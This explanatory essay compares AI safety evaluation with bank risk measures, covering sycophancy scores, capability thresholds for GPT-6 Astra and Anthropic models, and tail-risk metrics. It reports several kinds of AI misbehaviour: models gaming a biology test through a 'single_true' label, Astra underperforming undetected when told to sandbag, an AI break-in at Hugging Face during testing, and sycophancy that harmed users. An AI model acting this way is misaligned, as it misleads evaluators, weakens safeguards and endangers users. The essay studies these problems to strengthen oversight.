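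### Sycophancy tests since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores for the company's next major model, measured on fixed messages that resemble real ones and could draw out a bad response. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

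These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, worries in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that such training will eventually make sycophancy harder to notice instead of removing it. He agrees, though, that making it less blatant was a large short-term improvement. The penalty in Gemini 4 Argon's training had a similar effect on that model's shortcuts. However, psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

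OpenAI's later publications put more emphasis on problems related to sycophancy. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of emotional reliance in October 2025. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes simulated conversations about emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, but its safety and health chapters have no separate sycophancy score. Sycophancy is also absent from the seven points in the safety overview of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI may well run sycophancy tests, but not featuring them makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the improvement has lasted.

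A broader OpenAI test covers the whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82 percent and GPT-5.3 Instant on 84 percent. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points in the Spec, or between two and three per point on average. If a point has three prompts, a model that failed all of them would lose only half a percentage point overall. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

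A dedicated sycophancy score can hide just as much. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight recent models 200 questions with their reasoning switched off, then had a scripted user push an answer or opinion three times. They counted how often a model that had not endorsed that answer or opinion at first endorsed it at the end.

| What the user pushed | Share of conversations in which the model endorsed it |
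|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to an easy logic puzzle | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a hard logic puzzle | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The rate across the conversations in the main statistical model was 13.2 percent, which describes the arguments about policy well but not the other situations. The kind of question affected the rate far more than which model answered it. A company that tested only established facts would conclude that it had nearly eliminated sycophancy. It could then release a model like the April version of GPT-4o, whose conspicuous failures included praise for users' own plans. The 77 percent isn't a failure rate, though, because a personal choice has no correct answer and supporting it may be reasonable.

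Anthropic found similar variation in real use. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic used these findings to make training examples for Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic does not credit the new examples with the whole improvement.

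OpenAI's tests and user trials conflicted again in August 2026, when it replaced the models behind ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of answers that broke its self-harm rules in difficult simulated conversations rose from 3.3 percent for the previous model to 9.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The user trials showed no increase in undesirable answers, and OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the difference.

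This decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The trials measured undesirable answers about self-harm as well as what users liked, and the simulated conversations were deliberately harder than normal use. But trials are a weak check on rare failures. At GPT-5.4's rate of banned self-harm content, a trial with 100,000 answers would include only about four with such content, and chance could easily hide a doubling of that rate.

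### How quickly the harm appeared and what OpenAI could undo

The charge of false comfort fits OpenAI, whose executives relied on good scores when they could have looked more closely. The scores made a bad decision look well supported, as optimistic reports did for UBS's management. The comfort was less complete at OpenAI, because the company considered its testers' doubts before overruling them. The decision also concerned personality and tone, for which OpenAI had less formal rules than for dangerous abilities.

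OpenAI discovered its problem much faster than UBS did, and it could reverse the release, whereas a bank can't return a bad holding for the price it paid. OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, complaints and its own monitoring had made the problem clear, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

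But restoring a model doesn't undo what happened to users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days and the reported problems extended over months, so the cases aren't evidence about HH in particular. The count also doesn't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

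The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were. GG had been in use since late March, and OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users' mockery of HH's absurd praise had forced OpenAI to withdraw it quickly, but GG's milder flattery had not led to a withdrawal in the month before.

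## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI had few formal rules for deciding whether GPT-4o's new tone was fit to release. The leading developers do have written rules for abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, and those rules rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold concerns how much help a model could give if it never refused, whereas a safety benchmark measures how often the model gives harmful help. Developers therefore often also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have trained not to refuse.

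### From a threat to a rule

A developer starts with a threat, such as an attacker using AI to break into well-protected systems, and decides what level of ability would make it much worse. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability means that it could open up unprecedented ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can do either of two things:

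- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Nobody can safely test a model's ability to cause harm on a working power grid, so testers use substitutes, such as known flaws in copies of real software. These may understate what a model can do, so developers add a safety margin. Once a model crosses a threshold, or comes too close to it, the developer must add safeguards such as filters on its answers, better security against theft, or limits on who can use it. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It runs early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a level. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, added "tracked" levels in some domains.

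The margin depends on whether a developer must show that a model is below the threshold or above it. Suppose the threshold is 50 points on a test, and the score has a standard error of 5. A developer that adds safeguards unless it is 95% sure that the model is below the threshold can omit them only if the score is under about 42 (50 − 1.65 × 5). A developer that adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure that the model is above the threshold can wait for a score of about 58. If a model scores 48, only the first developer adds safeguards.

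### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached this capability threshold.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force when Claude Opus 4 was released, Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. If a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Opus 4 was too close to the thresholds to be released under ASL-2, so Anthropic treated it as if it had crossed one. It tightened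 security against theft of the model and added filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2.

Under the 1996 banking rules, regulators treated a bank's VaR model as sound until it had produced at least five exceptions in a year, whereas Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was safe enough for the weaker safeguards.

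Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 had not reached a higher threshold, for autonomy, which would have required ASL-4. Some of its evidence was not public, but METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, received this evidence later in 2025 while reviewing another Anthropic report.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 over Astra, then an unreleased model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with additional safeguards.

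The tests that OpenAI had used to identify High capability, a set of internal hacking exercises and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, were saturated by then, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. OpenAI instead used several harder tests, including ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed code and the correction, and tries to build an attack. It earns credit for each of 16 steps, or full credit if it gets V8 to run arbitrary code.

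Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on a model's ability. The score may also overstate Astra's ability, because Astra remembered some old flaws from its training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one that it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two flaws that nobody had reported. On another new test, which used software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke into one.

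These results showed a large improvement, but OpenAI had not defined what score on these tests would count as Critical, so it relied on expert judgement. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra long assignments to attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. They supervised it for safety and confirmed its results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

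The definition requires "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes two targets in its account of this work. The company decided that these two, together with the other results, were enough. That seems reasonable because few programs are better defended than browsers and operating systems, but another developer with the same evidence could have waited for more.

OpenAI applied its existing definition and placed Astra above the threshold, although it had good commercial reasons to wait. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and Constantin reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost. The company was also about to rewrite its framework, which would have been a convenient time to move the threshold.

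### Pass marks without a probability

For biology, OpenAI does set pass marks, which it calls indicative thresholds. The tests in the table are proxies for the Critical level. Where OpenAI reports results for both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra, the table gives the better one.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations change a protein's function (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
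| Predicting which animals' cells a coronavirus can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Predicting which proteins will bind (now retired) | 30% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Designing DNA that binds strongly (now retired) | 90% | 11.3% | 13.7% |

OpenAI based the first two thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult. The tests also need care. In the protein-binding test, one of five candidates was correct, but the model wasn't told how many were. Some earlier versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software that included "single_true". Someone who knew this could score about 20 percent by guessing, so part of the score depended on a fact unrelated to biology.

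Astra was well below every threshold in the table, so moderate changes to them would not have altered the result. But no calculation connects an R² of 0.60 with a probability of an epidemic. The experts had to judge what level of skill would be worrying without first agreeing how much risk was too much.

### Risk thresholds as a way to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for deciding how much risk is acceptable before setting capability thresholds. Its examples come from industries that already set limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly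 acceptable. An AI equivalent might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

Such a limit is more principled than a capability threshold because it refers to the harm that people want to avoid. It also makes it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing what its own model can do. The difficulty is in estimating the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates too unreliable to decide a release, so they propose an indirect use:

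1. Set a limit on the probability and severity of some harm.
2. Model the steps by which an AI system could lead to that harm.
3. Use the model of those steps to find the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Make that ability the capability threshold, and test for it.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose the limit is an added risk of 0.01 percent a year that someone acquires a biological weapon. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly

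n × Δ × (1 − s),

where n is the number of people who seriously try each year, Δ is how much the model raises each one's chance of success, and s is the share of attempts that safeguards stop. If 50 people try and there are no safeguards, Δ may be at most two in a million. If safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts, Δ may be a hundred times larger, or two in 10,000. These two values of Δ would be the capability thresholds for a model without safeguards and for one with them.

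The calculation also shows why Koessler and colleagues don't want it to determine the decision. Nobody knows whether n is 5 or 500, and that uncertainty alone changes both thresholds by a factor of 100. Someone would then have to work out which test score corresponds to a given Δ.

Like AI developers, aircraft engineers can't confirm by testing alone that they meet their safety limit, which is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming it would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of individual parts, but no such rates exist for estimating how likely a terrorist is to succeed with a chatbot's help.

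Koessler and colleagues also object to their own idea because a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, a problem familiar from banking. Capability thresholds don't remove this incentive, since a company can also test for an ability half-heartedly. But an outsider can repeat a test more easily than re-estimate how many terrorists there are. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, with risk estimates as one input. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits on risk.

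Developers have partly moved in this direction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for regular Risk Reports with outside review. In these reports, Anthropic rates risks with words such as "low" and "very low". These ratings are risk estimates, but without numbers, a reader can't tell where one ends and the next begins.

### The European Union's compute threshold

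The EU AI Act uses a much simpler threshold. As Koessler and colleagues explain, it classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it puts stricter requirements on the developer. A common rule of thumb estimates this count by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and falls below the threshold, while a model of the same size trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10^25 and exceeds it. The two models would be almost equally able to do harm. The count does not depend on what the model learned or who can use it, but it is easy to verify and available before training begins, so Koessler and colleagues recommend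 it as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

### Who does the measuring, and in how much time

In autumn 2024, 166 experts rated 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). They generally agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how companies set and check thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They also agreed that model tests have serious limitations and that reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking. Most wanted companies to disclose when a model exceeds a threshold, but the experts disagreed on much of what should happen next.

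The survey is evidence of what experts fear, but not of what companies have done. More than half of the 379 people invited did not take part. Schuett and colleagues also note that respondents were not asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made thresholds seem better supported than they are.

Testing conditions have been a more concrete problem. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some outside testers said they now got days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often shared a single connection with capped use, so they ran out of requests before finishing a thorough test. Harder tests also cost more. One company asked to build a cybersecurity test from unpublished flaws found that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

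A hurried test is more likely than a longer one to put a model below a capability threshold, even if everyone involved is honest. Finding a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but finding nothing means either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester needed more time. Suppose that getting a model to show some ability takes ten days' work on average, with the same chance of success at any moment. A tester with four weeks would find it 94 percent of the time (1 − e^(−28/10)), and a tester with three days only 26 percent of the time.

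Outside testers also depend on the companies for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that they have to stay on the companies' "good side". OpenAI has since tried placing assessors from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes the arrangement and its rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This should give the assessors better access, though OpenAI still decides whom to invite.

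### Results just below a threshold

Banks under-reported risk more when another exception would have moved them from the green zone to the yellow. A capability threshold could give a developer a similar incentive to understate a model's capabilities, since crossing the threshold can mean delays, extra costs and restrictions that annoy customers.

One sign of this would be an unusually large number of results just below a threshold. Begley and colleagues looked for such a pattern among banks, but no one can yet do the same for AI developers, who have made far fewer threshold decisions and have used different tests for them. A few near misses would be weak evidence, because if each new model scores five points higher than the last, some model has to land within five points below the threshold before another crosses it.

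Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is in dispute. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI's ability to speed up this research had saturated. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

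In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The measurements are too rough to show whether a developer has crossed a threshold set near a doubling of its pace of progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included.

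The size of the speedup also depends on whether the current pace is compared with the earlier pace or with what it would be now without AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI has made the work 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Anthropic's "not yet twice" and METR's "about twice" could therefore both be right. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information could help its competitors.

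In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 again rated this risk as low because, it said, the model remained well below the level of the company's own researchers and engineers. After the next model, Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. He accepted another decision, also a close one, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but he asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz could find no figure that would have counted as too high.

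Anthropic also changed both of these thresholds between its two Risk Reports (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the new definitions as more detailed, so the changes may well have made them clearer. As with JPMorgan's change of VaR model, comparing the old and new definitions side by side would show whether the new ones are more lenient.

This shows that when tests saturate, the decision depends on the judgement of a company with a stake in the answer. It doesn't show that Anthropic kept a result below a threshold on purpose. With Opus 4 and Astra, however, companies accepted extra safeguards that they could probably have argued their way out of. Shared thresholds might reduce the temptation to keep results below them, because a company that crossed one would know that its competitors faced the same rule. OpenAI has suggested this, but *OpenAI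 proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

### A limit on the source of harm

A capability threshold is a limit on something that could cause a loss, whereas VaR is an estimate of the loss itself. The closest equivalent to a capability threshold at a bank is a cap on face value, which most of UBS's business lines lacked. Developers and banks cannot backtest these limits by counting exceptions, because neither includes a forecast of how often something will go wrong. A year without a catastrophe would therefore not show that a capability threshold was set at the right level.

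Capability thresholds account for severity better than a pass rate does, because developers write them specifically for the worst harms. But they too fail to distinguish degrees of severity above the top threshold. OpenAI has no level beyond Critical, so a model that barely met the definition would have the same classification as one that could disable a country's power supply. OpenAI could still give the second model stronger safeguards, but the classification would not require it to.

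Capability tests can understate risk, as value-at-risk does when it is calculated from calm data, but for different reasons. The tests may have been too short or too easy, or the model may do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests, the model could do so without being detected. Undetected underperformance would be especially harmful in a capability test, where a low score means weaker safeguards. There is no public evidence that a model has stayed below a threshold by deliberately doing badly.

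OpenAI's framework had a more basic gap, which the break-in at Hugging Face exposed. OpenAI had not placed the models that broke in at Critical, since Astra, the first model it placed there, was not involved. Below Critical, the framework required safeguards for release but not for development, and the break-in happened during a test. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. The framework had in effect treated the danger from unreleased models below Critical as negligible, much as UBS's reports had treated hedged positions as zero. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued afterwards that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model can do harm during training or internal tests.

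The safeguards that a threshold triggers can also give false comfort. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in one of its filters relevant to chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed by the company for eleven months, and revised its assessment of past risk. Retesting the model's abilities would not have found the gap, because the fault was in the filter.

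## Expected shortfall and stress tests as replacements

After the crisis, bank supervisors turned to expected shortfall and stress tests, and AI researchers have begun to borrow both.

### The average of the worst losses

If Q(u) is the VaR at level u, the expected shortfall at level β is

ES(β) = [1 / (1 − β)] × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from β to 1.

Expected shortfall at confidence level β is the average loss in the worst 1 − β share of outcomes. The two portfolios in the opening section both had a VaR of $10 million, but their expected shortfalls at 99% were $12 million and $1 billion.

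The user still has to choose β. At 97.5%, the average covers the worst 25 of the 1,000 scenarios instead of the worst ten, which reduces the disaster's weight in the average but doesn't hide it. If the 15 added scenarios cost $10 million each, the expected shortfalls are $10.8 million and $406 million.

In 2016 the Basel Committee decided to replace VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall in the capital rules for trading losses. If losses follow a bell curve, 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and 99% VaR is 2.33, so the change matters mainly for portfolios whose extreme losses are larger than a bell curve implies. The Committee's revised rules, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), also require banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a year of severe market stress.

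By late 2026 the switch from VaR to expected shortfall was still unfinished. Canada and Japan had adopted it, but the European Union had postponed its start to January 2027. The British regulator had proposed delaying the rules for banks' internal models until 2028, and large American banks had opposed the version their regulators proposed in 2023. Many of the world's biggest banks therefore still calculated their capital from VaR.

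### Two loans that look safe separately

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999) lists properties that any sensible risk measure should have. One of them, which VaR can violate, is that the risk of two holdings together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

Suppose a bank lends 100 to each of two borrowers. Each has a 4 percent chance of repaying nothing, and the two defaults are independent. Each loan alone has a 95% VaR of zero, because the chance of any loss is below 5 percent. But the chance that at least one borrower defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 percent, so the two loans together have a VaR of 100.

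| Holding | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans of 100 | 100 | 103.2 |
| One loan of 200 | 0 | 160 |

A bank that put the loans on separate desks and added up the desks' VaRs would report zero risk. VaR also ranks the riskier choice as safer. Lending the whole 200 to one borrower brings the VaR back to zero, although it raises the chance of losing everything from 0.16 percent to 4 percent. Expected shortfall correctly ranks the single large loan as riskier, and its figure for the two loans together (103.2) is well below the sum of their separate figures (160).

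Any rule that judges each risk separately has a similar weakness. If a developer accepted every hazard with less than a 5 percent chance of occurring, ten independent hazards at 4 percent each would all pass, but the chance of at least one occurring would be about a third. Developers assess capability thresholds one domain at a time, so the total risk can be too high even when the results in every domain are acceptable.

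### Why expected shortfall is harder to check

A supervisor can backtest VaR by counting the days on which losses exceed it. Expected shortfall is an average over the worst days, so no single day's loss can show that a forecast of it was wrong.

Part of the difficulty in comparing expected shortfall forecasts is mathematical. One way to compare forecasters is to penalize their errors using a rule that gives the correct forecast the lowest average penalty. For a 99% VaR, the penalty could be $99 for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and $1 for every dollar by which it falls short. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) showed that no such rule exists for expected shortfall alone.

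Suppose a scoring rule always gave the lowest expected penalty to the correct forecast of the average loss in the worst half of outcomes. Portfolio A always loses 1, so the correct forecast is 1. Portfolio B loses 2 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so its correct forecast is also 1. If a coin toss decides which portfolio the forecaster faces, the expected penalty is the average of the expected penalties for A and B. A forecast of 1 has the lowest expected penalty for each portfolio, so it must also have the lowest for the coin toss. But the correct forecast for the coin toss is 1.25, because its worst half consists of losses of 2 (an eighth of all outcomes) and losses of 1 (three-eighths). The rule would therefore favor a wrong forecast, so no such rule can exist.

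*Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2016) shows that a suitable scoring rule does exist if the forecaster gives VaR and expected shortfall together. Supervisors can therefore compare models in principle, but they still have little data, because the worst 2.5 percent of a 250-day year is about six days. If a portfolio has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of losing $1 billion, it has a 78 percent chance of getting through a year without such a loss, so a model that leaves out that loss will usually look accurate. The Basel Committee's new rules still count VaR exceptions for backtesting.

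Chatbot testers have far more data than banks, since the worst 2.5 percent of 12,000 answers is 300. But they have trouble measuring how severe each failure is, because a harmful answer, unlike a trading loss, has no dollar amount attached.

### Ranking language models by their worst answers

On a pass–fail test, expected shortfall gives no information beyond the failure rate. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the average over the worst 1 percent of answers is the failure rate divided by 1 percent, up to a maximum of 1. Two models with the same failure rate therefore get the same score, however much their worst answers differ.

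Testers therefore need a graded score. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave eleven language models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated each answer for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliability, without knowing which model had written it. For each kind of harm, the study combined the ratings into a number h between 0 and 1, with extra weight on the harshest judge. It then calculated a total for each answer:

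L = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄).

An answer with no other harm gets an L of 0.69 if its bias score is 0.5, 2.3 if it is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.99. The logarithm spreads out the values for severe answers, which would otherwise bunch together just below 1. The main result for each model is the average L over its worst 5 percent of prompts, about 45 of the 901.

| Model | Average over all prompts | Average over worst 5% | Rank by overall average | Rank by worst 5% |
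|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 11 | 11 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped second and third place in the rankings, and the other nine models stayed where they were. The swap may be due to the choice of prompts, since the two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap.

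No pair of models in Abhishek and colleagues' results supports their stronger claim, that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has less than half the tail figure of the next-best model, but its average is also only about a third of the next-lowest. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, although the study presents them as a case in which the tail reverses a decision. Rejecting every model with a tail figure above 4 would leave the same five models as rejecting every model with an average above 0.6.

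Severity still matters. SHARP's ordinary average already gives severe answers more weight than mild ones, so the study doesn't compare expected shortfall with a plain pass rate. It also took only one answer per prompt, which would miss harmful answers that appear only after many attempts. Any two answers in a test of social bias are also likely to differ far less in severity than an offensive stereotype and a recipe for nerve gas do.

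Rankings may change more on other tests. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) cites Nitsure and colleagues (2024), who found that ranking models by their worst answers gave a different order from ranking them by how often they won comparisons.

### The size of a tail and its shape

Expected shortfall measures the size of a tail. Two tails of equal size can still have different shapes, meaning that the chance of ever-larger losses falls quickly in one and slowly in the other. Beyond a high cut-off, many distributions approximately follow

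P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where the excess is the amount by which a loss passes the cut-off, σ sets the scale, and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ means a heavy tail, and a negative one means that losses have a maximum.

Suppose a thin tail has shape ξ = 0 and scale σ = 10, and a heavy tail has ξ = 0.5 and σ = 5. The average excess over the cut-off is σ/(1 − ξ), which is 10 for both, so with the same cut-off they have the same expected shortfall. But among losses past the cut-off, about one in 22,000 exceeds it by more than 100 in the thin tail, compared with one in 121 in the heavy tail. Because expected shortfall is an average, it can obscure the risk of an extreme loss, though less completely than VaR does.

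Zhou tested whether the tail index shows differences between language models that the average and the size of the tail do not. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 text fragments, and the classifier Detoxify scored the completions for toxicity. Before the full runs, Zhou set conditions for a positive finding. Two models had to have nearly equal average scores and nearly equal averages for their worst tenth. There also had to be enough extreme scores, the formula had to fit them, and the tail index had to stay about the same when the cut-off moved slightly. If a pair met these conditions, Zhou would count a difference in the index if it was more than 0.10 and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

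These checks caught three results that could easily have been mistaken for discoveries. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input appeared to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

In the full data, none of the four models had heavy tails once Zhou converted the Detoxify scores to a scale with no upper limit. The index at the 99% cut-off was then between about 0 and −0.18. Estimates from the original scores had suggested very heavy tails in all four models, but they were distorted because Detoxify scores can't exceed 1 and the most toxic completions had piled up just below that limit.

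At a 97% cut-off, the indices for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to differ by 0.139. The difference did not hold at nearby cut-offs, because Qwen's index rose and fell by more than that as the cut-off changed.

No pair of models met every condition. Zhou also scored each completion by how improbable it was under another model. The formula didn't fit those scores for any model, so Zhou did not compare the shapes.

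The experiment found no difference in shape, but it doesn't show that none exists. Only one of the six pairs was similar enough to compare fairly. Its tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and Zhou's procedure would detect a true difference of exactly 0.10 less than half the time. Zhou also chose the final scale and cut-off after seeing problems in the data, although no cut-off gave a positive result once all the checks applied.

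By Zhou's formula, an ordinary statistical test needs about 1,570 scores beyond the cut-off from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. If the cut-off marks the worst 5 percent of scores, that takes about 31,400 prompts per model. A bank would need about 125 years of daily results for the same precision. Estimates of tail size need less data, and Zhou considers them the better choice for a test like this one.

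### What bank stress tests achieved

A stress test estimates a bank's losses in a hypothetical disaster without anyone having to estimate how likely the disaster is. Kathryn Judge describes the official tests in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft. The regulator invents a scenario, such as a deep recession in which unemployment rises and asset prices collapse. The bank supplies data on its holdings, and the regulator uses its own model to estimate the bank's losses. If too little capital would remain, the bank usually has to build up more by cutting dividends or share buybacks.

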